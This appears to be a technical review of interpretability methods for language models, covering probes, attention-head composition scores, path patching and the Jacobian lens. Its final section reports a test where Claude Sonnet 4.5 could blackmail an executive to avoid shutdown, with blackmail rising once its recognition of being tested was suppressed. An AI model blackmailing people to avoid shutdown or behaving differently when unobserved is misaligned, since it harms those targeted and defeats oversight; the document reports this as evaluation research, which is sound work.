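Multiplying the weights by the data's covariance matrix corrects this. The result is an "activation pattern" that shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. In the example, the pattern is (1, 0). For an OLS decoder with one target, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target. Ridge regression weights approach this same direction as the penalty grows.

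Haufe and colleagues nevertheless argue that penalties don't make weights interpretable. In a simulation with 64 channels, they found that the classifier's weights had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern without a penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Converting the weights to a pattern raised the correlation to at least 0.96. They chose the penalty by how well the classifier predicted, so this doesn't contradict the result for a penalty chosen by intervention. They also warn that a high-variance artefact slightly correlated with the target can dominate a covariance pattern, much as the highest-variance direction could in Llama.

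### Probes that classify

The derivation covers regression on a numerical target, but most probes are logistic classifiers. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a ridge penalty to logistic probes intended for steering, but choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out data. The experiments with the small transformer suggest that this method could select a poor steering direction.

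Sadeghi and Becker (2026) come closest to testing this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, although they calculate their classifiers from a formula instead of training logistic ones. The formula has the same form as in regression. Along each principal direction of within-class variation, the weight is the difference between the class averages divided by the sum of the variance and a penalty. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches that of the difference between the averages.

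The experiments tested 13 penalties, plus the plain difference, on three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strength of each edit was adjusted so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. This kept a direction from doing worse just because its edits were smaller.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was fitted with a larger penalty than the most accurate probe in all three models. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But on truthfulness, directions from the most accurate part of the penalty range changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the plain difference did.

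The gap was smaller for sentiment, where the most accurate probe steered about as well as the plain difference. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the plain difference, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering. So the most accurate probe isn't always a weak steering direction, and the best penalty for steering depends on the concept and the data.

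## Finding what later components read from the network's weights

A probe is trained to decode a chosen property from the activation, so it may find a direction that the network doesn't use. Researchers can also start with the weights of the later components that read the activation. In the toy adding network, the output weights alone show that the output reads only the i + j + k unit. A transformer is harder to inspect this way because it has thousands of these components, and each one reads a mixture of directions.

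### What each component can read

An attention head reads the residual stream through three matrices. The query matrix W_Q reads the current token, the key matrix W_K reads each token the head could attend to, and the value matrix W_V extracts what the head will move. The head's attention score between the current token i and an earlier token j is:

score = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)

These scores set the head's attention weights, and an output matrix, W_O, writes the weighted average of the values to the stream.

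In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions and each of these matrices covers 64 of them. The 64 dimensions that W_V responds to are its read subspace, and the 64 that W_O can write to are the head's write subspace. Changing the activation only along the other 704 dimensions does not change the extracted values, except through rescaling by layer normalisation. A neuron reads only one direction, its row of input weights.

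Almost every direction in the residual stream, and possibly every one, will be read by some later component. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, four times the number of dimensions in the stream, so together their input weights can span the whole stream. It is therefore more useful to ask which components respond to a direction, and how strongly, than whether any do.

### Scoring a connection

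Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for how much a later component reads of what an earlier one writes. If W is the writer's matrix and R is the reader's, the composition score is:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

The norm ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a head that writes, W is the product of W_O and W_V. A later head can read the result through its queries, keys or values, which researchers call query, key and value composition. For query and key composition, R combines W_Q and W_K, because a key direction that no query matches can't change the attention score.

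Suppose a writer in a two-dimensional stream adds only multiples of (1, 0). A reader along (1, 0) scores 1, a reader along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the writer, scores 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a reader along (0, 1) scores 0. When each side has only one direction, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them.

The score is harder to interpret with more directions. If the writer writes equally along both dimensions and the reader reads equally along both, nothing is lost, but the score is √2 / (√2 × √2), or 0.71 again. Two heads that match perfectly along 64 equally strong directions score only 0.125.

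Researchers therefore need to know what score to expect by chance. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves that randomly rotating the reader's or writer's directions gives an average C² of exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 Small, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036, so a score of 0.125 is well above chance even though it looks small.

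Elhage and colleagues subtracted a similar baseline when they applied the score to a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Most pairs of heads scored below chance. The main exception was key composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. (A software bug affected their original figure, and they later added a corrected one.) The first-layer head mostly attends to the previous token. The second-layer heads are *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. They can do this only because the first-layer head records in each token's stream which token came before it.

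### Channels between heads in GPT-2

The composition score worked less well on a real language model. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model has to choose "Mary" over "John". Earlier work had established that duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before, inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this signal, and mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it. But pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs.

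For example, suppose two heads each use 64 equally strong directions, of which they share exactly one, and the rest are perpendicular. The shared direction transmits perfectly, but because the other 63 don't match, C is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half the chance level.

Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 parts with a singular value decomposition:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

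Each part reads along one direction, writes along one direction and has a strength s. When they scored the parts separately, the channels stood out. One part of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a connection score with mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. The duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its parts.

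They looked at one case each of query, value and key composition. They found narrow channels for query and value composition, but not for key composition, which they tested between a previous-token head and an induction head. This may be because the heads have to convey different amounts of information. An inhibition head only has to convey whether to avoid the first name or the second, which fits in one dimension, whereas a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before.

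To test the channels, they deleted one part at a time from the weights and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the best-matched part of an inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although for one of the four heads it had little effect. They also tried keeping only one part of each inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the best-matched parts, and to 0.04 when they kept the parts that each head writes most strongly. The strongest signal a head writes can therefore be nearly useless to a particular later head, and a researcher who looked only at the head doing the writing would have picked the wrong direction.

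Replacing an inhibition head's output with a fixed vector along its channel also made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the vector's sign, regardless of what the names were. When Merullo and colleagues swapped the channels' content between sentences, they removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the right name and changed its answer 35% of the time. A direction found by gradient descent for the same purpose had somewhat larger effects, 111.5% and 45.1%. But that direction was optimized to have a large effect, whereas the channel came from the weights, so the channel is less likely to be a dormant pathway of the kind Makelov and colleagues described.

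The same channels also affect a task in which the model reads a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Setting three inhibition channels to values chosen for the position of the right answer raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. Choosing those values required knowing the answer, so the result shows that the mover head can respond to these channels, but not that the model normally sets them well.

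### A map of every connection

Merullo and colleagues relied on years of earlier work on GPT-2 Small to know where to look. In August 2026, Wang published a map that doesn't require such knowledge. Wang scored every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Pythia-6.9B, including every neuron and the embedding and unembedding steps. GPT-2 Small has about 633 million such pairs and Pythia-6.9B has about 134 billion. With an efficient method, computing the scores on one consumer graphics card takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

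Scoring above chance is too weak a test for deciding which head pairs are connected, because more than half of all pairs pass it after training. In an untrained GPT-2, about 4% of head pairs score more than two standard deviations from chance for key composition. After training, 89% do, with 55% above chance and 34% below.

Wang therefore compares each pair with others of its kind, such as all key connections between heads three layers apart. A pair counts as an edge if its score is exceptionally high for that group, with a cutoff meant to keep false positives to 5%. A false positive here is a pair that is no more strongly coupled than is typical for its group. Information may still pass between the heads in such a pair, and an edge doesn't guarantee that any does.

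GPT-2 Small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately, and 1,051 of them (3.7%) are edges. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B each have about 1.5 million, of which roughly 115,000 (7.6%) are edges. In GPT-2 Small, linked heads are typically five layers apart, and heads ten or eleven layers apart are about twice as likely to be linked as heads in neighbouring layers. A researcher who checks only the next layer could therefore easily miss the important heads that read a given head's output.

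Neurons are connected too. If their directions were random, fewer than one pair of neurons in GPT-2 Small should have a cosine above 0.23, but 78,861 pairs do. For the 2,066 pairs above 0.5, the typical correlation between their activity on ordinary text is 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This fits with one neuron driving the other, but two neurons that respond to the same words would also be correlated.

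As a check, Wang looked for the known induction circuit. The previous-token head 4.11 had the highest key score of any head with all five of GPT-2 Small's main induction heads. A standard algorithm for finding clusters in a network also put those five heads in one community of 30. Wang then ablated whole communities, by fixing each head's output at its average, and measured how much of the model's ability to copy a repeated string of random tokens was lost:

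| Model | Heads in the community | Loss: whole community | Loss: five main induction heads | Loss: random heads outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 3.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 63.7% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 6.9% |
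| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 41.3% | 2.9% |

(The last column ablates as many heads as the community has.)

The two smaller GPT-2 models give the clearest results. In GPT-Neo, ablating random heads also destroys well over half of the copying, and in Pythia-2.8B the community is so large that it explains little. Removing a group that contains the known induction heads should stop induction, so removing only the other 25 heads in GPT-2 Small's community is more informative. This still destroyed 72.9% of the copying, even though the five induction heads remained.

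None of this tests individual edges, since ablating a head cuts all of its connections at once. Head 4.11, the one head that stands out in the map, has the strongest key connection to every induction head, yet ablating it alone reduced copying ability by only 1.9%. Other heads presumably supply the same information.

A test with neurons comes closer to checking the scores themselves. Wang ranked neurons by how strongly they connect to the induction heads and ablated the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of GPT-2 Small's neurons. This reduced copying by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Ablating the top 100 reduced it by less than 1%, so neurons do support copying, but the effect is spread across many of them.

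Wang also combined the scores of all the heads to find two directions in the stream that seem critical for induction. Deleting them removed 82% to 96% of the copying in six models, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text. The loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models, which is still a large increase, and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. A rise of 9.7 nats divides the typical probability of the right next token by about 16,000, so the deletion damaged far more than copying in the Pythia models.

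The ranking of connections also depends on the measure. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score gives most weight to each head's few strongest directions. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures only how much two subspaces overlap. If the subspaces share some axes and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared axes. Across all head pairs in GPT-2 Small, the two measures agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop occurs because a pair can enter this group by scoring high on just one measure, but the two lists of strongest connections still differ considerably.

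The top connections on the new measure more often link heads from the known names circuit, which counts in its favour. However, the measure treats a direction that a head barely reads the same as one it reads strongly. It also doesn't help detect narrow channels. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 Small's stream overlap by about 5.3 on this scale, so a pair that shares only one perfect channel would score below chance.

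### When one job is spread over several heads

All of these methods treat a head as a single reader. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead use training to find the units. They break each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. This resembles the singular value decomposition, but there can be more subcomponents than dimensions, and they don't have to be perpendicular. The method looks for subcomponents of which only a few are needed on any given input. The rest must be removable in any combination without changing the output, even when the combination is chosen adversarially to do the most harm.

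They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the second attention layer (layer 1, counting from 0), most query and key subcomponents were spread over several heads. One query-key pair accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing that pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

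So several heads attend to the previous token for the same reason. They could all be moving the same information, which would make most of them redundant, or each could be moving something different. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads' read subspaces, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary. These subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, while the heads' write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. The effects were small, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the results only weakly suggest that the heads read from distinct subspaces. One possible reason for the heads to do so is that a single head can't read enough dimensions to carry everything useful about the previous token.

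This is one behaviour in a small model, but if it is common, labels such as "previous-token head" are a poor guide to what later components read from a layer, because two heads can attend to the same token and extract different information. Ablating one such head would then remove only some of what the model reads from the previous token.

### From edges to a readout circuit

Suppose a subspace at layer 12 carries the city. To learn how that information reaches the output, a researcher first needs to find which later components could read the subspace. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) does this for subspaces that interventions had already shown to matter. It multiplies each later head's query or value weights by the subspace's directions and ranks the heads by the size of the result. The heads whose value weights aligned with the subspace for the answer token were mainly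 in later layers.

The second step is to check which of these readers the model relies on. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream, so it can't tell which reader made the difference. Path patching isolates one connection. As *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the paper that mapped the names circuit, describes it, the procedure for a sender head and a receiver head is:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a different one, and save every head's output.
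2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the different sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record what the receiver's queries, keys or values would now be.
3. Run the original sentence a final time, replacing only that input to the receiver, and measure how the answer changes.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 rules out routes through a third head. The MLPs run as normal, so the connection may still pass through them.

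The researcher then treats each confirmed reader as a new writer and repeats both steps until the paths reach the output. Most people work backwards from the output instead. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) starts with the heads that affect the output directly, finds the heads that most affect those, and continues until it has explained the behaviour. Working backwards guarantees that every component found matters to the answer, but it may never reach the layer the researcher cares about. To establish that the output depends on layer 12 through a particular reader, the researcher needs to show both that the reader depends on layer 12 and that the output depends on what the reader takes from it.

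Testing a whole set of paths together also helps. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) does this in a two-layer model with two induction heads. Its baseline hypothesis is that paths through these heads don't matter. Replacing the activations on those paths with ones from unrelated text changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token, so the hypothesis is clearly wrong.

Using the weights to choose which connections to test can greatly reduce the amount of patching. Testing every connection between heads in GPT-2 Small would take 28,512 separate interventions, while Wang's edges give a shortlist of 1,051. However, the shortlist may omit narrow channels, like those that Merullo and colleagues found only after splitting up the heads.

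Some methods combine the weights with the activations on a particular prompt. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) built a graph of GPT-2's heads for the names task, where each edge is one head's direct effect on a later head's attention score. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with a method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ lists every combination of an earlier component and one of the head's read directions. It removes the most influential combinations one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed combinations become edges, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads they came from.

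On the names task, the method gave an average of 154 edges per prompt in GPT-2 Small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B. An earlier version needed 639 and 7,086 edges. Most of the signals used a single read direction, which agrees with the narrow channels in *Talking Heads*.

Franco and colleagues also found that the same heads can receive different signals on different prompts. In GPT-2 the circuit depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M it depended more on the wording. When they gave models the task in four languages, the heads were largely the same but the signals were often specific to the language. So a readout circuit found on one kind of sentence may not apply to another, even if both involve the same components. Their criterion is whether a head keeps attending to a token, which is not quite the same as whether the model keeps its answer.

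### What the weights leave out

Weights show what a component can read, but not what it reads on a given input. Wang describes the map as showing possible connections rather than the ones in use. In *Talking Heads*, head 8.3 has an especially strong connection to the mover head 9.9, but deleting the part of 8.3 responsible for it changed the mover head's attention on the names task by less than 0.01. Merullo and colleagues suspect that head 8.3 identifies plausible continuations in ordinary text, but when they pushed activations along its channel on such text, the effects on the mover head were inconsistent.

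A component that reads from a layer may be active and still have no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query subcomponent that responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, because two key subcomponents respond to those words. For example, it is active in "she was" but normally changes nothing.

What a head moves also comes to depend on context during training. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) replaced each head's output with a prediction based on its average attention between each pair of tokens. Early in the training of three Pythia models, this left the loss unchanged, but around the time induction appeared it began to raise the loss, and the effect kept growing. So in a trained model, neither the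 weights nor a head's average behaviour is enough to tell what the head is reading at a given moment.

A composition score also ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. The low-variance directions that caused problems for the OLS probes could therefore score highly with some later component. Weighting directions by their variance, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, avoids this problem but requires running the model on data.

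Layer normalisation lets a direction outside a reader's subspace affect what the reader receives, because the network divides the activation by a measure of its overall size before each read. Suppose the network scales the activation (3, 4) to a length of 1, and a neuron reads only the first number. The neuron receives 0.6, but if the second number changes from 4 to 0, it receives 1. In a stream with hundreds of dimensions, a single direction usually contributes too little to the overall size for this to matter much. But in GPT-Neo-125M, one dimension holds 43% of the stream's variance, which may be why ablating random heads did so much damage there.

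An attention head can read a signal without changing how it distributes its attention, because each token's share depends on its score relative to the others. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the head gives them 73% and 27% of its attention. If the head reads a signal from both tokens that raises each score by 3, those percentages stay the same. A neuron can also fail to respond to a direction that it reads. If a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and the sum is currently −3, then raising it by 2 has no effect, while raising it by 4 does. The read subspace therefore limits what can affect a component directly, but how much of that subspace matters varies with the input.

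The last difficulty is the number of indirect paths. At each layer of GPT-2 Small, information can pass through one of twelve heads or skip them all and stay in the residual stream. From the middle of the network, with six layers left, there are 13⁶ (about 4.8 million) paths to the output, not counting MLPs or the different tokens involved. Most of these paths probably carry almost no information, but the effects of many weak paths could add up, and researchers would miss them if they used path patching to test only the strongest connections. They can instead measure an activation's average effect on the output through all paths at once, but this doesn't show which components read the activation.

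## Describing an activation by its effect on the output

A researcher can approximate everything downstream of a layer with a single matrix, then use that matrix to translate an activation into words. This avoids tracing the many paths from the layer to the output.

### The logit lens

The simplest version, the "logit lens", skips the later layers. *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist, introduced it. The researcher takes an activation from the middle of the network, applies the unembedding step that normally follows the last layer, and lists the words with the highest scores. In the largest GPT-2 model, for example, the text "model with 175" produced "million" at some middle layers and a comma at later ones.

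The logit lens works only if all layers share the same coordinates, so that the direction for "Paris" at the last layer also stands for "Paris" at layer 20. Nothing in a transformer's design guarantees that. Each layer could rotate the activation before working on it without changing the network's answers, but the logit lens would then produce nonsense. The post suggests two reasons this mostly doesn't happen: each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

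Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, work out what the logit lens leaves out. If a block adds f(h) to the stream, a small change Δh comes out of that block as (I + J)Δh, where I is the identity matrix and J holds the derivatives of f. With two blocks left, the total effect is:

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The four terms are the direct path (I), the path through the first block, the path through the second, and the path through both. The logit lens keeps only the direct path.

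Suppose the first number in a two-number stream represents France, and the second raises the score of "Paris". A later neuron reads the first number and adds three times its value to the second. For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0, but the neuron then changes the stream to (1, 3), so the real score is 3.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that includes the missing terms. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. The recipe is:

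1. Run the model on a prompt and save the activation at layer ℓ and token t.
2. Compute how a tiny change to that activation would change the final residual stream, at token t and at every later token t′.
3. Average these Jacobians over tokens and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by the average, then apply the usual rescaling and unembedding.

In symbols:

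J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives back the logit lens.

The Jacobian on a single prompt reflects both what an activation generally disposes the model to say and how the model uses it in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep only the general disposition. A high score for "spider" then means that the activation would tend to make the model say "spider" at some point in a typical context, even if the model isn't about to say it.

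In the toy adding network, the derivatives of the output with respect to the three hidden units are 0, 1 and 0 on every input, so this approach correctly assigns no effect to the i + j unit. A regression that predicts the output from the units can't establish this, because i + j plus k is the total, so weights of 1, 0 and 1 fit as well as 0, 1 and 0.

A similar contrast appears in real models. The "tuned lens", an older method, also uses one linear map per layer, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction, which makes it a probe for the output. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens was the best predictor of the next word at every layer, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. But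 as with the probes for birth years, the better predictor's direction had less effect on the output. On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, removing the J-lens direction for that step changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned-lens or logit-lens direction.

The two approaches would agree under ideal conditions. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout, using a relative of Stein's lemma. In one dimension, the lemma says that if x follows a normal distribution, then for any smooth function g:

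average of g′(x) = (covariance of x and g(x)) / (variance of x)

The J-lens measures the left side, and the right side is the ordinary least squares weight. With g(x) = x³ and x standard normal, both equal 3. But if x is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3 while the regression weight is 1, because x³ and x are the same at those two points. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the output also depends on other tokens, so the two methods can give different directions.

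### The J-space

At each layer, every word in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector, which is a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more words than dimensions, so any activation can be written as a combination of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as only the combinations that use a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with nonnegative coefficients.

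Suppose a two-dimensional stream has four J-lens vectors, pointing right, left, up and down, and only one can be used at a time. The J-space is then the two axes. The activation (3, 1) has a J-space part of (3, 0) and a remainder of (0, 1).

In the middle layers, around 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at above-chance levels, and they never explain more than 10% of the activations' variance. If later layers used only the J-space, most of what the stream contains would go unused.

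### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether models use these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of two concepts in an activation. With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of V, the new activation is:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The vector c holds the activation's coordinates along the two concepts, and σ swaps the two coordinates. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the activation stays the same.

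Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the unspoken intermediate concept from spider to ant changed the answer to "6". On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model was still computing the answer from the concept, rather than that the swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" vector contained some of "8".

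They then built a probe direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. The J-space part held only about 10% to 15% of such a direction's variance. On 90 questions, they swapped each part separately:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe direction | 61% |
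| Rest of the probe direction | 28% |
| Rest of the probe direction, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

A small part of a reasonable probe direction therefore affected the answers more than the rest of it did. Swapping the rest still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The last row suggests that later layers convert some of that information into J-space form before using it.

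A single vector can also affect several kinds of answer. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, successes ranged from 42 of 48 for countries to none of 48 for numbers. Most failures occurred where the original concept's J-lens vector was weak before the swap, so the model may have been using some other direction.

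### Readable through the lens and still unused

A word can appear in the J-lens without affecting the model's output on a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap had no effect when the task was to continue the passage or say whether the language changed partway through.

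This is a good example of a model using information differently in different tasks, but it is weaker evidence that continuing a passage doesn't involve the J-space. The experimenters made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still have got "Spanish" from the passage.

A second experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every token. When the model continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. The same swap then changed the answer to "65". The model must track length in some form to break the lines correctly, so the J-lens can also miss information that the model uses.

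### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, leaving in place those for words the model was already likely to output. This changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary documents than on two-step questions. The text stayed fluent, but it lost conclusions the model had drawn from the context, such as the nationality of a botanist mentioned in a passage.

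Of the 14 tasks, sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text were barely affected. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarisation, analogies and sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them in its activations.

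Ablating the J-space also impaired trivia recall, so the J-space isn't used only for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need it. For longer outputs such as sonnets, the ablation may also have removed words that the model was planning to write later.

### Connections to other weights

If many components use the J-space, the model's weights should respond more strongly to J-space directions than to random ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding single directions into the next MLP and measuring the size of its output. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did, while the directions that individual neurons write to produced outputs no larger than random directions did.

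Part of this follows from how the vectors are computed. Suppose the later layers multiply the first dimension by 10 and leave the second unchanged. A word whose unembedding vector is (1, 1) then has the J-lens vector (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the first dimension. Directions chosen for their effect on the output therefore tend to be ones that later layers amplify.

Another test sorted features from a sparse autoencoder into six equal groups by how closely they aligned with a few J-lens vectors. For each neuron, the researchers found the feature that best matched its input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for 17% of neurons. At the peak, the most aligned group had 42% and the least aligned had 6%. The neurons' output weights showed the same ordering. The argument about amplification doesn't explain this, because output weights determine what a neuron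 writes.

Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space content between tokens. Ablating the top 1% of them changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the experimenters planted a concept in the activations and asked the model what it noticed, ablating these heads reduced how often it named the concept from 54% to 9%. Ablating random heads didn't reduce it.

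### What an average can hide

A direction that raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest has an average effect of zero. The J-lens would give that word a score of zero, although the direction changes the word's score in every context.

The lens may still detect such a direction through another word. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between A and B, repeating its last choice if the result had made it happy and switching if not. A "repeat" direction has no consistent effect on "A", because the last choice could have been A or B. But the model can also talk about repeating, so "repeat" appeared in the lens. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions reversed the model's choice.

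Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much effects vary. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature of Gemma-2-2B at a time, in up to 64 contexts where it was active, and recorded the change in the score of every word. Each feature therefore gave a cloud of arrows, one per context. If the arrows all have length 1 and the average cosine between pairs of them is c, the length of their average is:

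√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

The average of 64 arrows of length 1 also has length 1 if they all point the same way, but its length is 1/8 if they are unrelated, so that c is 0.

They selected features that were active in nearly all examples of four tasks, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Of 239 such features (counting a feature once per task), 159 had effects whose geometry the method could not define, and 74 had diffuse effects. Only three had effects in a consistent direction, and another three had effects within a small subspace. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to promote different words.

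The features mattered as a group. On a label-lookup task, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features left it at 93.6% on average. In the weakest result, the gap was much smaller, at 95.7% against 98.3%. Hoang and colleagues didn't test each feature individually in this way, so some of the 159 may do very little.

Exact cancellation seems to be rare. None of the 239 features had effects that lay mostly along one line in opposite directions, and only 14 of about 10,600 features involved in recalling a city's country did. Scattered effects are a more common problem. However, Hoang and colleagues measured only effects on the next word, in one small model. A feature with scattered effects on the next word could still have a consistent effect on later words, and the J-lens includes those later effects.

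### Missing words and noisy readings

The J-lens can identify only single-token concepts. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and a more abstract idea may not appear at all. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the activations just before it would appear in a set of passages, subtracted the average for other words, and divided by the variance plus a small penalty, much as Sadeghi and Becker did for their classifiers. The template lens performed about as well as the J-lens on single-token concepts, for both reading and swapping, and much better on longer ones. So a method that uses no information from the later layers can find directions that those layers use. Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes gave the final answer instead of an intermediate step.

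J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Those layers may not hold concepts that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be too crude an approximation that far from the output. Some readings make no sense even in the middle layers, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts relate.

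Noise is a bigger problem for edits than for reading. A researcher can ignore an odd word in a list, but removing an imprecise direction leaves some of the concept behind and damages something else. An edit can also change behavior without acting on the concept it targets. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" reduced how often its output called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The edit may have removed the model's recognition of the test, or it may just have made those words harder to write, which would have changed the rest of its reasoning. The two-step swaps are more convincing because the intermediate concept appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

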